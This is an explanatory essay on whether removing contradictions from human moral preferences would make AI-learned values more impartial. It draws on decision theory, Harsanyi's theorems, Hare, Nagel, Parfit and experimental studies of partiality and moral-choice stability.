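# Does making human preferences coherent push learned values toward impartiality?

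## What are coherence, partiality and impartiality?

Value learning is the branch of AI research in which a system infers what people care about from their choices and judgments, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. People contradict themselves when they judge moral cases, and most give more weight to family, friends and compatriots than to strangers. A designer who wants usable values from these choices and judgments will usually want to remove the contradictions. Whether that also removes the favouritism depends on how coherence and impartiality are related. Philosophers and economists were studying both long before language models existed.

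In a hypothetical case, Mara has one spare course of an antibiotic. Her child has a mild infection, her neighbour has a serious one, and a stranger on another continent will die without the drug. When asked to choose between two of them at a time, she picks her child over the neighbour and the neighbour over the stranger. But she picks the stranger over her child, because she can't let a person die to spare her child a few days in bed. These choices form a cycle, though each is easy enough to understand.

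To get a ranking from Mara's answers, a system has to overrule at least one of them. Overruling the last gives child, neighbour, stranger, which is the most partial ranking. Overruling the first gives neighbour, stranger, child, and overruling the second gives stranger, child, neighbour. Ranking by medical need alone (stranger, neighbour, child) requires overruling two of the three. So a learner that changes as few answers as possible will not produce the impartial ranking here. A learner that favours short rules might produce it by choosing "sickest first", but it might also choose "nearest first", which is just as short.

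One of Mara's answers could also be a slip. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, over three to five sessions, and repeated six of the pairs in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) put the same kidney questions to the same people in ten sessions over two weeks, and warns that unstable answers could leave an AI tool misaligned with the people it learned from. All the patients were strangers to the participants, so these studies measure unsteadiness rather than favouritism, but they are still a reason not to read much into any single answer. Keswani and colleagues think that whether a system should follow the earlier answer,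 the later one or neither depends on whether the person reconsidered or was merely tired.

Favouritism is common, though far from universal. In *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025), pollsters asked roughly 64,000 people in 60 countries to divide a hypothetical $1,000 between a stranger and someone closer to them, such as a relative, friend or neighbour, where both recipients had the same standard of living. About 26% split the money equally every time, while 17% never gave the stranger more than a fifth. Respondents favoured family members much more than people who shared only their religion or ethnic background.

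### Three senses of coherence

Coherence is freedom from contradiction, and it comes in different forms for judgments, beliefs and preferences.

Judgments are logically consistent if all of them can be true at once. Suppose Mara thinks that a parent may always put her own child first, that keeping the antibiotic would be putting her child first, and that keeping it would be wrong. These cannot all be true. She can restore consistency by giving up any one of them, and logic does not determine which one she should give up.

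Beliefs that come in degrees are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists the basic ones: no claim has a probability below zero, a logical truth has probability one, and if two claims exclude each other, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their separate probabilities. Someone who breaks these rules is open to a set of bets that each look fair to her but together guarantee a loss. In an example from a supplement in the encyclopedia, a person is 51% sure of a claim and also 51% sure of its denial. She will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true, and 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false, so she pays $1.02 for a certain $1. Probabilistic coherence governs Mara's beliefs about whether a parcel will reach the stranger, but not how much she should mind if it doesn't.

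Preferences have their own conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out for any options A, B and C:

- Completeness: either A is at least as good as B in the chooser's eyes, or B is at least as good as A.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a gamble that gives B with some probability, and C otherwise, is at least as good as the gamble that gives A with that probability, and C otherwise.

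Mara's preferences violate transitivity, and the standard objection to them is the "money pump". Suppose she plans to give the drug to the neighbour. She would pay a little to switch to her child, a little more to switch to the stranger, and a little more to switch back to the neighbour, which would leave her with her original plan and less money.

Independence requires that if Mara would rather help the neighbour than the stranger, she should still prefer that when both parcels have the same one-in-ten risk of getting lost in the post. Many people violate this seemingly harmless rule in a pair of gambles that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s, and they don't seem irrational for doing so.

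Completeness is more doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether anyone should have to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Most decision theorists require only that a person could fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking the other rules. The gaps matter for value learning because a system that has to act will fill them on Mara's behalf, possibly in a more partial or more impartial way than she would have.

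A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes in a way that reproduces a chooser's preferences. If her preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, there are always numbers that rank the options as she does. Measuring how much she prefers one option to another requires gambles. Suppose Mara ranks helping her child first, her neighbour second and a stranger third. We can assign 1 to "the child gets the drug" and 0 to "the stranger gets the drug". If she is indifferent between helping the neighbour for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of helping her child and a 1/4 chance of helping the stranger, then helping the neighbour has a utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such numbers exist exactly when preferences over gambles satisfy the three conditions above and a fourth, continuity: for any three outcomes,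 some gamble between the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

These numbers measure Mara's preferences, not how much good the drug does each patient. Without further assumptions, they also don't allow comparisons between one person's utility and another's. Calling Mara partial requires separate information about how much each patient would gain.

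### What impartiality requires

The usual formal test for impartiality is to swap people's identities and see whether the evaluation changes. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman, 2024) distinguishes two versions. Anonymity requires that any distribution of welfare be exactly as good as any reshuffling of who gets what. If Mara's child has 5 units and the stranger has 2, that must be as good as the reverse. Permutation Invariance requires only that if one distribution is at least as good as another, it remains so after the same reshuffle of both.

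With finitely many people and a complete, transitive ranking, the weaker condition implies the stronger one. Suppose a swap between the child and the stranger made things worse. By Permutation Invariance, repeating the swap would make them worse still. But the second swap restores the original distribution, which can't be worse than itself. Neither condition requires adding up welfare, so a ranking that gives extra weight to whoever is worst off can also satisfy both.

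In infinite populations, impartiality and coherence can conflict. Goodman and Lederman present a proof, which they credit to Amanda Askell, that Permutation Invariance is incompatible with completeness if a change that helps someone and hurts nobody is an improvement. Let A and B be two separate infinite groups. In one world everybody in A is well off and nobody else is; in the other, everybody in B is well off and nobody else is. Reshuffling who is well off turns each world into the other, so neither can be better, and completeness makes them equally good. If one member of A then stops being well off, the first world gets worse, so it must rank below the second. But infinitely many members of A are still well off, so another reshuffle exchanges the two worlds and neither can be better, which is a contradiction. Goodman and Lederman keep impartiality and give up completeness.

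Everyday impartiality is narrower than indifference among all people. The philosopher Bernard Gert argues that a person is impartial only in some respect and toward some group. In that respect, it makes no difference to her actions which members of the group gain or lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) gives the example of a professor who has five children and sits on a hiring committee. She can be impartial among her children in the care she gives them, and impartial among the job candidates, while still putting her own children ahead of everyone else's. So a question about whether a system is impartial needs to specify the respect and the group.

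Brad Hooker thinks Gert's account fits some rules badly. His example in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?* is a rule that tells people to favour friends and family with their own time and money when the benefits are about equal. Anyone who follows this rule pays close attention to who gains, but Hooker argues that she can still apply it impartially if only the distinctions in the rule guide her. He therefore separates three levels at which people can be impartial. They apply a rule impartially if they don't bend it for their favourites. They act impartially if equal concern for everybody directly determines what they do each day, which would mean giving money away until strangers gained no more from it than they lost. They choose rules impartially if the justification for those rules gives equal weight to everyone's good.

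A rule that lets parents favour their children may survive an impartial assessment, because close relationships are a large part of a good life and partiality would be hard to eliminate. Hooker also limits partiality in action. He thinks it would be wrong to give one's mother an extra minute of happy life when a stranger could have had an extra decade. Because partial choices can have impartial foundations, they give a learner only weak evidence of partial ones. Mara may favour her child because her child counts for more with her, or because she thinks the world goes better when parents look after their own.

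### Two kinds of partiality, and distance

Partiality is giving some people's interests more weight than others' because of who they are or how they are related to the chooser. In agent-relative partiality, the favoured people change with the chooser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses the example of phoning a friend. If my reason to call is that it will make someone happy, a stranger's equal happiness would be just as good a reason. But if my reason is that it will make *my friend* happy, the underlying principle refers to whoever is acting, so it gives each of us reason to make our own friends happy.

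Fixed-group partiality does not refer back to the person who holds it. "Favour the French" is the same instruction for a Parisian and a Kenyan. Hooker imagines someone who judges all moral rules by how they affect the best songwriters, and someone else who judges them by how they affect sports stars. Neither has any personal tie to the people they favour. Both are neutral in the sense that they give everyone the same aim, but they lack equal concern for all.

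Both kinds fail the swapping test, and one person's answers may not show which kind they hold. The survey by Cappelen and colleagues also asked people to divide money between someone from their own country and someone from anywhere in the world. A French respondent who leaves more to the French person might hold "favour your compatriots" or "favour the French", and we would have to ask them what a Kenyan should do to find out which. The difference matters for what a system learns, because a machine has no children or compatriots. It can adopt "favour the French" as it stands, but under "favour your own" it has nobody to favour until it acts for a particular person.

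Concern that fades with physical distance is different from concern that depends on relationship or group membership. Mara's daughter is still her daughter after moving abroad, and a foreigner may live on Mara's street. Physical and social closeness usually go together, so their effects are hard to separate in data. Marshall and Wilks (2024), in *Does Distance Matter?*, varied them separately. They showed American adults and children aged five to nine pairs of strangers who lived a walk or a flight apart and had the same or different food, music and games. They then asked whether one stranger would *have to* help the other. Older children and adults were more inclined than younger children to take physical distance into account. When the researchers replaced shared tastes with explicit group membership, participants of all ages generally saw a stronger duty to help within the group.

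That seems to conflict with earlier work by Nagel and Waldmann, which Marshall and Wilks also report. In that work, physical distance had no effect on helping once it was separated from shared group membership, how vivid the need was and how likely the help was to work. Marshall and Wilks told participants that people can donate money across any distance, but they concede that participants may still have thought it easier to help someone close by. So it is unsettled whether distance alone matters to people. If donors give more locally, a learner should not infer that they value distant people less, because the donors may doubt that the money will arrive.

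### Three claims to keep apart

"Coherence leads to impartiality" can mean several things, which call for different evidence.

The entailment claim is that coherent values must, as a matter of logic, be impartial. A single coherent but partial chooser would refute it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) repeats AI researcher Rohin Shah's argument that any history of behaviour fits some utility function, since the function can rank that history above every other. If so, coherent preference alone rules out no behaviour, including partial behaviour, and the entailment claim would need a stronger notion of coherence.

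The weaker tendency claim is that coherent partiality is possible, but removing the contradictions from actual human judgments usually makes them more impartial. Whether this is true depends on the judgments and on how the contradictions are removed, so testing it requires measuring partiality before and after. AI Impacts gives a reason to expect little change. A creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably end up valuing a red ball at twelve blue ones, without acquiring a wholly new aim. By the same reasoning, a person who counts one neighbour as worth ten to fifteen strangers would settle on about twelve, which is still far from counting them equally. AI Impacts offers this as a plausible hypothesis, without data, and Mara's case is less tidy because her answers conflict about which side to favour as well as how strongly.

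The companion claim is that something that tends to accompany coherence pushes learned values toward impartiality. One candidate is a preference for simple principles, which may enter when people adjust principles and particular judgments to each other until they fit (philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium). Another is pooling, where a system fits one set of values to many people's judgments and their separate loyalties may cancel out. In language models, a third candidate is whatever the model learned before consistency training, which trains it to give answers that agree with one another.

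Traits that accompany coherence are hard to separate from it even in simple data. In the kidney study, Keswani and colleagues found that participants whose choices depended on a wider range of patient features gave less stable answers to the repeated pairs. Filtering those data for stable answers would therefore also select for people with simpler rules. If the values learned from the filtered data then looked more impartial, stability and simplicity would be equally plausible explanations.

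## Do the axioms of rational choice forbid favouring some people?

A single coherent but partial chooser would refute the claim that the axioms entail impartiality. Suppose a father ranks outcomes by W = 3c + s, where c is 1 if his child survives and 0 if not, and s is the number of strangers who survive. He can save one stranger for certain or attempt a rescue that has a 40% chance of saving his child. Saving the stranger is worth 1 to him and the attempt is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so he attempts the rescue. Someone who gave both people a weight of 1 would value the attempt at only 0.4 and save the stranger.

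The father's preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. They are complete and transitive because he ranks every option by a number, and numbers can always be put in order. Independence holds because mixing two options with the same chance of a third shrinks the gap between them without reversing it. Continuity holds because, for any three options he ranks from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to him as the middle one. For example, a one-in-three chance of saving his child is exactly as good to him as saving one stranger. He is also safe from money pumps, because he pays only for swaps that raise the expected value of W, and no series of such swaps can lead him back to where he started.

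The father would pass the same checks if he gave his child a weight of 1.01 or a million instead of 3, and so would someone who gave double weight to the French. He would violate continuity if he preferred any chance of saving his child, however small, to saving a stranger for certain, because then no gamble on the child would be exactly as good to him as saving the stranger. But he could satisfy continuity and still be far from impartial, for example by giving his child a weight of a trillion.

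This permissiveness is deliberate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls decision theory a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside which desires are appropriate. John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) describes the philosophical view behind it. A moderate follower of David Hume thinks that no preference is irrational by itself, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger, but that some combinations of preferences are. On this view, anyone who thinks the father is wrong to count his child three times needs a moral argument, because the father's preferences are coherent.

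### What coherence removes

Coherence rules out cycles like Mara's and weights that change with the wording of a question. Suppose the father gives his child a weight of 3 when a doctor asks whom he wants to save, but a weight of 2 when the doctor asks whom he would let die. He then values the 40% attempt at 1.2 under the first wording and 0.8 under the second, so his choice reverses although nobody's prospects have changed. The same reversal happens for any chance of success between one in three and one in two. To be coherent, he has to use the same weight under both wordings, but that weight could be 3, 2 or 1.

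Exchange rates can also conflict. Suppose he treats his child as worth two neighbours, a neighbour as worth two strangers, and his child as worth three strangers. The first two rates imply that his child is worth four strangers. He could raise the third rate to four, which would make him more partial, or lower one of the first two to 1.5, which would make him less partial. Coherence requires the rates to agree, but it doesn't determine which change he should make.

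Some philosophers doubt that cycles are always irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Larry Temkin for the argument that the feature that matters most may depend on which options we are comparing. Speed might matter most when we compare one pair of cars, and safety when we compare another. Mara could defend herself in the same way, since closeness seems to matter most when she compares her child with the neighbour, and need when she compares her child with the dying stranger. Broome replies that once we have fully described an option, its desirability can't depend on the alternatives. If the comparison changes something about the option, that change belongs in the description.

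### Harsanyi's theorems

The economist John Harsanyi came closer than anyone to deriving equal concern from coherence. In 1955 he published a theorem, now known as the social-aggregation theorem, which shows that a coherent moral ranking must add up individual utilities if it also respects what is good for each person. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, present it with three premises:

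- For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- The moral ranking of prospects satisfies the same conditions.
- Ex-Ante Pareto: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better.

Their proof uses an example where Ann and Bob share fruit. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each person's utility scale can run from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. An apple has a utility of 0.6 for Ann, and a strawberry has a utility of 0.5 for Bob. The moral scale runs from 0, where both get coconuts, to 1, where both get bananas. The aim is to find the moral value, x, of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

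1. Let *a* be the moral value of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, and *b* the moral value of giving Bob a banana and Ann a coconut. By Ex-Ante Pareto, both are above 0.
2. When Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, the moral ranking has to follow Ann's good. For her, an apple is exactly as good as a 60% chance of a banana and a coconut otherwise. So an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob has a moral value of 0.6*a*. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann has a moral value of 0.5*b*.
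3. Now compare two ways of using a coin toss. In the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, while tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Either way, Ann has a 50% chance of her apple and Bob has a 50% chance of his strawberry. By Ex-Ante Pareto, the two tosses are equally good.
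4. The first toss is worth 0.5x, and the second is worth 0.5 × 0.6*a* + 0.5 × 0.5*b*. So x = 0.6*a* + 0.5*b*.

The moral value is a weighted sum of the two people's utilities. Applying the same formula to two bananas shows that the weights *a* and *b* add up to 1, but the premises don't determine what each weight is. They could be half each, or 0.75 for Ann and 0.25 for Bob, which is the father's ratio of three to one. The theorem holds whether the weights come from one parent's loyalty or from pooling many people's answers.

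Equal weights have a meaning only if we can compare how well off Ann is with how well off Bob is. The unit on a utility scale is arbitrary, so we could stretch Ann's scale to three times its length and rewrite the three-to-one sum as a sum with no weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk therefore add the swapping test as a premise, which they call the Principle of Impartiality. If Ann at a high level and Bob at a low one is exactly as good as the reverse, then a rise from low to high must add the same amount to the moral total for Ann as for Bob. The weights are then equal, but only because impartiality was one of the premises.

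In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi on other points but concedes this one. She writes that if people's well-being is comparable, his theorems lead to weighted utilitarianism, in which some people's well-being may count for more than others'.

In another argument, first published in 1953, Harsanyi assumes impartiality from the start. He imagines a rational and sympathetic observer who has an equal chance of taking anyone's place, along with that person's tastes. One prospect is morally better than another if this observer would prefer it. With two people, the observer weights each person's utility by a probability of one half. *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes a passage showing that Harsanyi thought a rational person's impersonal preferences would equal the average of everyone's utilities "without any additional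 ethical postulates".

But the equal chance is an ethical assumption. If the observer instead has a 75% chance of becoming the father's child and a 25% chance of becoming the stranger, then on the same utility scale the observer ranks outcomes by 0.75c + 0.25s, which is the father's W divided by four. This observer is as coherent as before but no longer impartial.

In John Rawls's version of the thought experiment, the choosers also don't know who they will be, but they make the worst position as good as possible instead of maximising expected utility. Greaves calls this rule "highly non-standard". The choosers are still impartial, because their ignorance leaves them nobody in particular to favour. Like the example of the father, who can follow expected utility theory and still favour his child, this shows that following the theory and being impartial are separate properties.

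The best-known objection to Harsanyi, pressed by the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark, is that his utilities come from choices between gambles, and nothing guarantees that they track well-being. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, whereas one person with 10 and another with none have a total of about 3.2. Total well-being is the same in both cases, but Harsanyi's sum is higher for the even split. This is prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off, rather than the utilitarianism Harsanyi wanted to defend.

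Greaves replies that before decision theory nobody had settled what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another. Calling one box twice the size of another is similarly unclear, since it could refer to the length of the sides, the area of a face or the volume. On her view, Harsanyi proposed a precise meaning where there had been none, so he could not have got an earlier one wrong. Sen would disagree, since he thinks we can judge the size of gains by introspection. The dispute matters for how much priority to give the badly off, but not much for favouritism, because either kind of sum can treat Ann and Bob alike or count Ann three times.

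Independence can even conflict with one kind of fairness, as the economist Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967. Suppose two strangers equally need a drug, only one course is available, and giving it to either of them would be equally good. Independence then implies that tossing a coin to decide who gets the drug is as good as choosing one of them directly. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both strangers a chance. A coherent ranking can place the toss higher only if it treats the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome.

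### The parallel with time

Preferring benefits that come soon resembles preferring people who are close, and we can easily calculate what consistency requires of preferences about time. AI researchers have fitted both standard formulas for discounting the future to language models' choices.

In hyperbolic discounting, the value of a reward falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the wait grows. Suppose someone values each reward at its amount divided by 1 + 0.2t, where t is the wait in days. When offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow, she values tomorrow's money at 110/1.2, or about $92, and takes the $100. When offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, she values them at about $14.29 and $15.28, so she plans to wait for the $110. But on day 30 she faces the original choice again and takes the $100. She might pay a small fee to reserve the later reward and another to cancel the reservation.

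Exponential discounting multiplies a reward's value by the same factor for each day of delay. With a factor of 0.9, $110 tomorrow is worth $99 today, so she takes the $100. Delaying both rewards by 30 days multiplies both values by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. She prefers the earlier $100 however far off the rewards are, and she doesn't change her mind as they get closer.

Any constant discount factor prevents reversals, including a factor of 1 (a discount rate of zero). But some constant factors give the future less weight than the inconsistent hyperbolic formula does. A benefit 30 days away is worth about 14% as much as the same benefit now under the hyperbolic formula, and about 4% under the exponential one. Someone who switched from the first to the second would become consistent but care less than a third as much about next month.

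The parallel isn't perfect. Hyperbolic discounting leads to preference reversals because the chooser keeps measuring delays from a new present. If she fixed her weights to calendar dates, even hyperbolic weights would give her a consistent plan. The father's child remains his child over time, so he only needs to keep his weights fixed to stay consistent.

### Selfish and generous people are both consistent

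Partial people could be less consistent than impartial ones, even though no axiom requires it. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) used the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) to test how consistently people share money. Someone violates GARP if she chooses A when she could have had B, and on another occasion chooses B when she could have had A with money left over. Longer chains of choices can violate it too.

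The researchers asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous participant. Most made eight such decisions, and those in the last session made eleven. The value of a token varied between decisions. In one, a token was worth three points if the student kept it and one point if the student gave it away, and in another these values were reversed. Each point was worth ten cents, and the researchers paid out one randomly chosen decision. Because the relative value of keeping and giving tokens kept changing, the students had many opportunities to make inconsistent choices.

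Only 18 subjects broke any of the consistency axioms, and for most of them a tiny change in one choice would have removed the violation. Three had serious violations. Andreoni and Miller checked that the test was demanding enough by simulating people who chose at random. Of these simulated people, 78% violated the axioms when they made eight decisions, and 95% did when they made eleven.

The students were consistent in pursuing quite different aims. Some fitted one of three simple patterns exactly, and Andreoni and Miller assigned the others to whichever pattern came closest:

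| Pattern | What the student maximises | Exact fit | Exact or closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Own payoff | 22.7% | 47.2% |
| Split equally | The smaller of the two payoffs | 14.2% | 30.4% |
| Give to whoever gains more | The sum of the two payoffs | 6.2% | 22.4% |

A student can pass the test perfectly by always keeping everything, which gives the other person a weight of zero, or by maximising the sum, which gives both people the same weight. Maximising the sum still left some room for favouring oneself, because every division gave the same total when a token was worth the same to both people. In those cases, six of the eleven students who exactly fitted the sum-maximising pattern kept all the tokens.

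Spite can be consistent too. In the last session, 34 students could also reduce both people's payoffs, and eight of them did, mostly when the other person was due to get more. Four of the eight still made choices that fit well-behaved preferences.

The experiment compared students' concern for themselves with their concern for strangers, with only a few dollars at stake, so it didn't test how people weigh their own children against strangers. It also didn't ask inconsistent students to revise their choices and then check whether they gave more. So it is good evidence that real people can be coherent and partial, but it doesn't show what happens to partiality when people remove the contradictions in their choices.

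### Does any behaviour count as coherent?

Rohin Shah argues that any behaviour fits some utility function. If he is right, it is no achievement for a chooser who favours some people to be coherent. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates Shah's point with a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. If whatever it does in each exact situation has a utility of 1 and everything else has a utility of 0, the twitching is perfectly rational. Similarly, a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and back has spent money to end up where he started, but we would not say the airline has exploited him, because he wanted the visit.

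Mara can escape her cycle by the same method. Suppose she distinguishes between "I help my child while my neighbour goes without" and "I help my child while a stranger dies". She can then rank the first highest, followed by helping the neighbour, helping the stranger, and the second. This removes the cycle without changing any of her choices. Broome's advice to describe options fully makes this possible, but he recognises that if people may divide outcomes as finely as they like, transitivity excludes nothing. He thinks we need some principle about which differences can justify a preference. Such a principle could bring in impartiality, for instance by excluding differences in who receives a benefit, but it would then be a moral premise and not a condition of coherence.

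The father satisfies the axioms without any such redescription. W counts only who survives, and he could easily have failed on that coarse description, as he does when his weights shift with the doctor's phrasing. Andreoni and Miller's students didn't need redescription either. The test used only the amount of money each person received, and most random choosers failed it.

Grace replies to Shah that coherence can matter without making any behaviour impossible, because it can make some behaviour more likely. Grace also argues that coherence applies to the motives inside a chooser as well as to its visible actions. In Grace's example, two couples sit in parked cars, one enjoying a chat and the other unable to agree on whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but only the second couple has a disagreement to resolve, and they will probably drive off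 once they do.

Grace also describes an assistant bot that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Some utility function fits these choices, but if the bot only wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, it has paid an extra dollar for classes its owner can't attend, and it has a reason to change. Grace doesn't know how strong this kind of pressure is, and notes that humans are still incoherent in Allais's gambles after hundreds of thousands of years.

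Any pressure toward coherence acts on conflicts between motives, and a strange or lopsided preference may involve no conflict. Grace's example is a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. If that is really what the creature wants, it isn't incoherent and has no obvious reason to change. The same is true of a father who consistently values his child as much as three strangers. He would have a reason to settle on a single number only if he wavered, say between two and four.

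## Does treating like cases alike forbid favouring one's own?

A father who always counts his child as worth three strangers satisfies the axioms of rational choice. But if he justifies this by saying "because she is mine", he has given a reason, and most people think a reason in one case must also be a reason in every case like it. Several philosophers have tried to derive equal concern for everybody from this consistency about reasons, which is a stricter kind of coherence than the axioms require.

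The usual starting point is universalisability, the requirement that a judgment about one case apply to every case with the same general features. The introductory essay *Richard Hare* gives the example of a promise. Suppose I think it would be wrong for you to break a promise to me, but fine for me to break the same promise to you in exactly the same situation with our roles reversed. My reasoning is mistaken, because the two cases differ only in who is who, and that is not a general feature.

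Universalisability allows a rule to be as narrow as we like, provided the rule doesn't refer to a particular individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* credits Hare, an Oxford philosopher, with distinguishing universality from breadth. "Always tell the truth" covers far more situations than "Always give true evidence on oath", but both rules are universal. "Always tell Mara the truth" is not universal, because it names a particular person.

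### Hare's argument from the word "ought"

Hare thought universalisability would yield much more when combined with prescriptivity, another feature he saw in moral language. On his view, nobody can sincerely say that a person ought to do something without wanting that person to do it. In an example from his 1963 book *Freedom and Reason*, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. If B just decides to imprison A, we may have no argument to offer him. But if B says that he *ought* to, he accepts a principle under which C should imprison him, and he is unlikely to want that. Hare argued that the same reasoning applies even if B has no debts, because B would still have to want prison for himself if he were ever in A's position.

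B can hold out if he is a fanatic who thinks debtors deserve a hard time and would accept prison as the price. Hare tried to close this gap in 1972, and he set out the full argument in *Moral Thinking* (1981):

1. To say what someone ought to do is to prescribe it for every situation with the same general features, whoever is in which role.
2. I could be in any of the roles, so I have to treat each of them as possibly mine.
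3. To treat a role as mine is to give its occupant's preferences the weight I would give them if they were my own.
4. So I can accept only a principle that gives equal weight to equally strong preferences, whoever has them.

Suppose Mara's child wants the antibiotic with a strength of 2, her neighbour with a strength of 5 and the dying stranger with a strength of 10. If Mara imagines herself in each position and adds up what she would want, she has to send the drug to the stranger. Her conviction that parents should put their own children first counts as only one more preference, which stronger ones can outweigh.

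Critics reject the second and third steps. Zeno Vendler argued that facts about how the word "I" works can't establish that there is a self that could have been anybody. Hare maintained that "I might be Napoleon" is true. He thought he could even consider being a stove or a mountain, though there would be no point, since he wouldn't care what happened to him if he were one.

The problem with the third step is how strongly it commits me to another person's wishes. If imagining myself as Napoleon commits me fully to his wishes, I can't prescribe his defeat at Waterloo, and by the same reasoning I can't prescribe Wellington's either. Hare needs a weaker commitment that gives Napoleon's wishes some weight, but no more than anyone else's equally strong wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether he can prove from the meanings of "ought" and "I" that we are committed to exactly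 this. He can't assume equal weight in the third step, because that is what he set out to derive.

J. L. Mackie objected more broadly that an analysis of words can't compel anyone to become a utilitarian. Peter Singer concedes this, but argues in *Reasoning towards utilitarianism* (1990) that Hare can still reach utilitarianism by borrowing some of Mackie's arguments. If Singer is right, using moral words consistently produces equal concern only with the help of other premises.

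Even if all four steps work, people's preferences can still produce favouritism, because parents want things for their children. Suppose a sick child wants a drug and her two parents want her to have it. If her preference has a strength of 4 and each parent's has a strength of 3, their total of 10 outweighs an orphan's preference for the drug with a strength of 8. Hare could avoid this by counting only people's preferences about their own experiences. But the encyclopedia's author points out that having to choose among such restrictions is embarrassing for a theory that is supposed to follow from logic.

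Hare also admitted that people can escape his argument by not making moral judgments. If Mara says "I'm giving it to my child" and makes no claim about what she ought to do, she hasn't contradicted herself. His argument therefore applies to moral judgments, and not directly to choices.

### Nagel on persons and times

Thomas Nagel began with reasons for acting instead of moral words. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he gave a general formula for these reasons, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Each reason corresponds to a description, R, and any person p has some reason to bring about any event that fits R.

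Every reason that fits this formula is universal, but R can take two forms. If R is "relieves the pain of p's child", each parent has a reason to help a different child. If R is "relieves somebody's pain", everyone has a reason to help every child. Nagel called reasons of the first form subjective and those of the second objective. Philosophers now usually call them agent-relative and agent-neutral, terms Parfit introduced in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

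Nagel argued that all genuine reasons are ultimately objective. He started from the premise that I am one person among others who are equally real, so I can describe my situation impersonally, without saying which person is me. He claimed that my practical judgments must still be able to motivate me when I make them from this impersonal viewpoint. If I judge that I have reason to relieve my pain, I must be able to make the same judgment about "that person" and be moved by it. A purely subjective reason doesn't meet this requirement, because it stops moving me once I leave out the fact that the person is me. Nagel thought that someone who accepted only subjective reasons would be a kind of solipsist, who didn't fully believe that other people are real.

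Critics reject the argument's claim about motivation. Mara can believe that a father on another continent is as real as she is, and that he has a strong reason to save his own child, without being moved to save that child. Her lack of motivation doesn't mean she has misunderstood anything about him.

Parfit reports that by 1984 Nagel had changed his mind and believed reasons could be relative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 2023 passage in which Nagel still grants that everyone's good is equally important from "the point of view of the Universe", a phrase he takes from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick. But he asks whether this viewpoint should dominate our practical reasoning, since each of us also has our own life to live.

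In his original book, Nagel drew a parallel between persons and times. Someone who sees no reason to provide for his future needs fails to see the present as one time among many, just as an egoist fails to see himself as one person among many. Parfit used a similar parallel to attack the self-interest theory, on which each person has most reason to do whatever makes his own life go best as a whole. Someone who follows this theory gives his pain next year as much weight as his pain today, but gives no weight to anyone else's pain for its own sake.

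| Theory | Neutral between times? | Neutral between persons? |
|---|---|---|
| Present-aim theory: do what best achieves your present aims | No | No |
| Self-interest theory: do what is best for your life as a whole | Yes | No |
| Impartial benevolence: do what is best for everyone | Yes | Yes |

Parfit argues that this mixture is unstable. When a moralist tells the egoist to help other people, the egoist asks why he should give weight to aims that aren't his. A present-aim theorist can then ask the egoist why he should give weight now to aims he doesn't have now. If the egoist replies that the force of a reason extends over time, the moralist can answer that it also extends over different lives.

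The egoist can restore consistency by becoming neutral about persons or by giving up neutrality about times. Parfit uses the argument to support a version of the present-aim theory. On that version, it is no less rational to care most about the people one loves than to care most about oneself or to care equally about everyone. An egoist who accepts Parfit's argument could therefore come to favour their own children.

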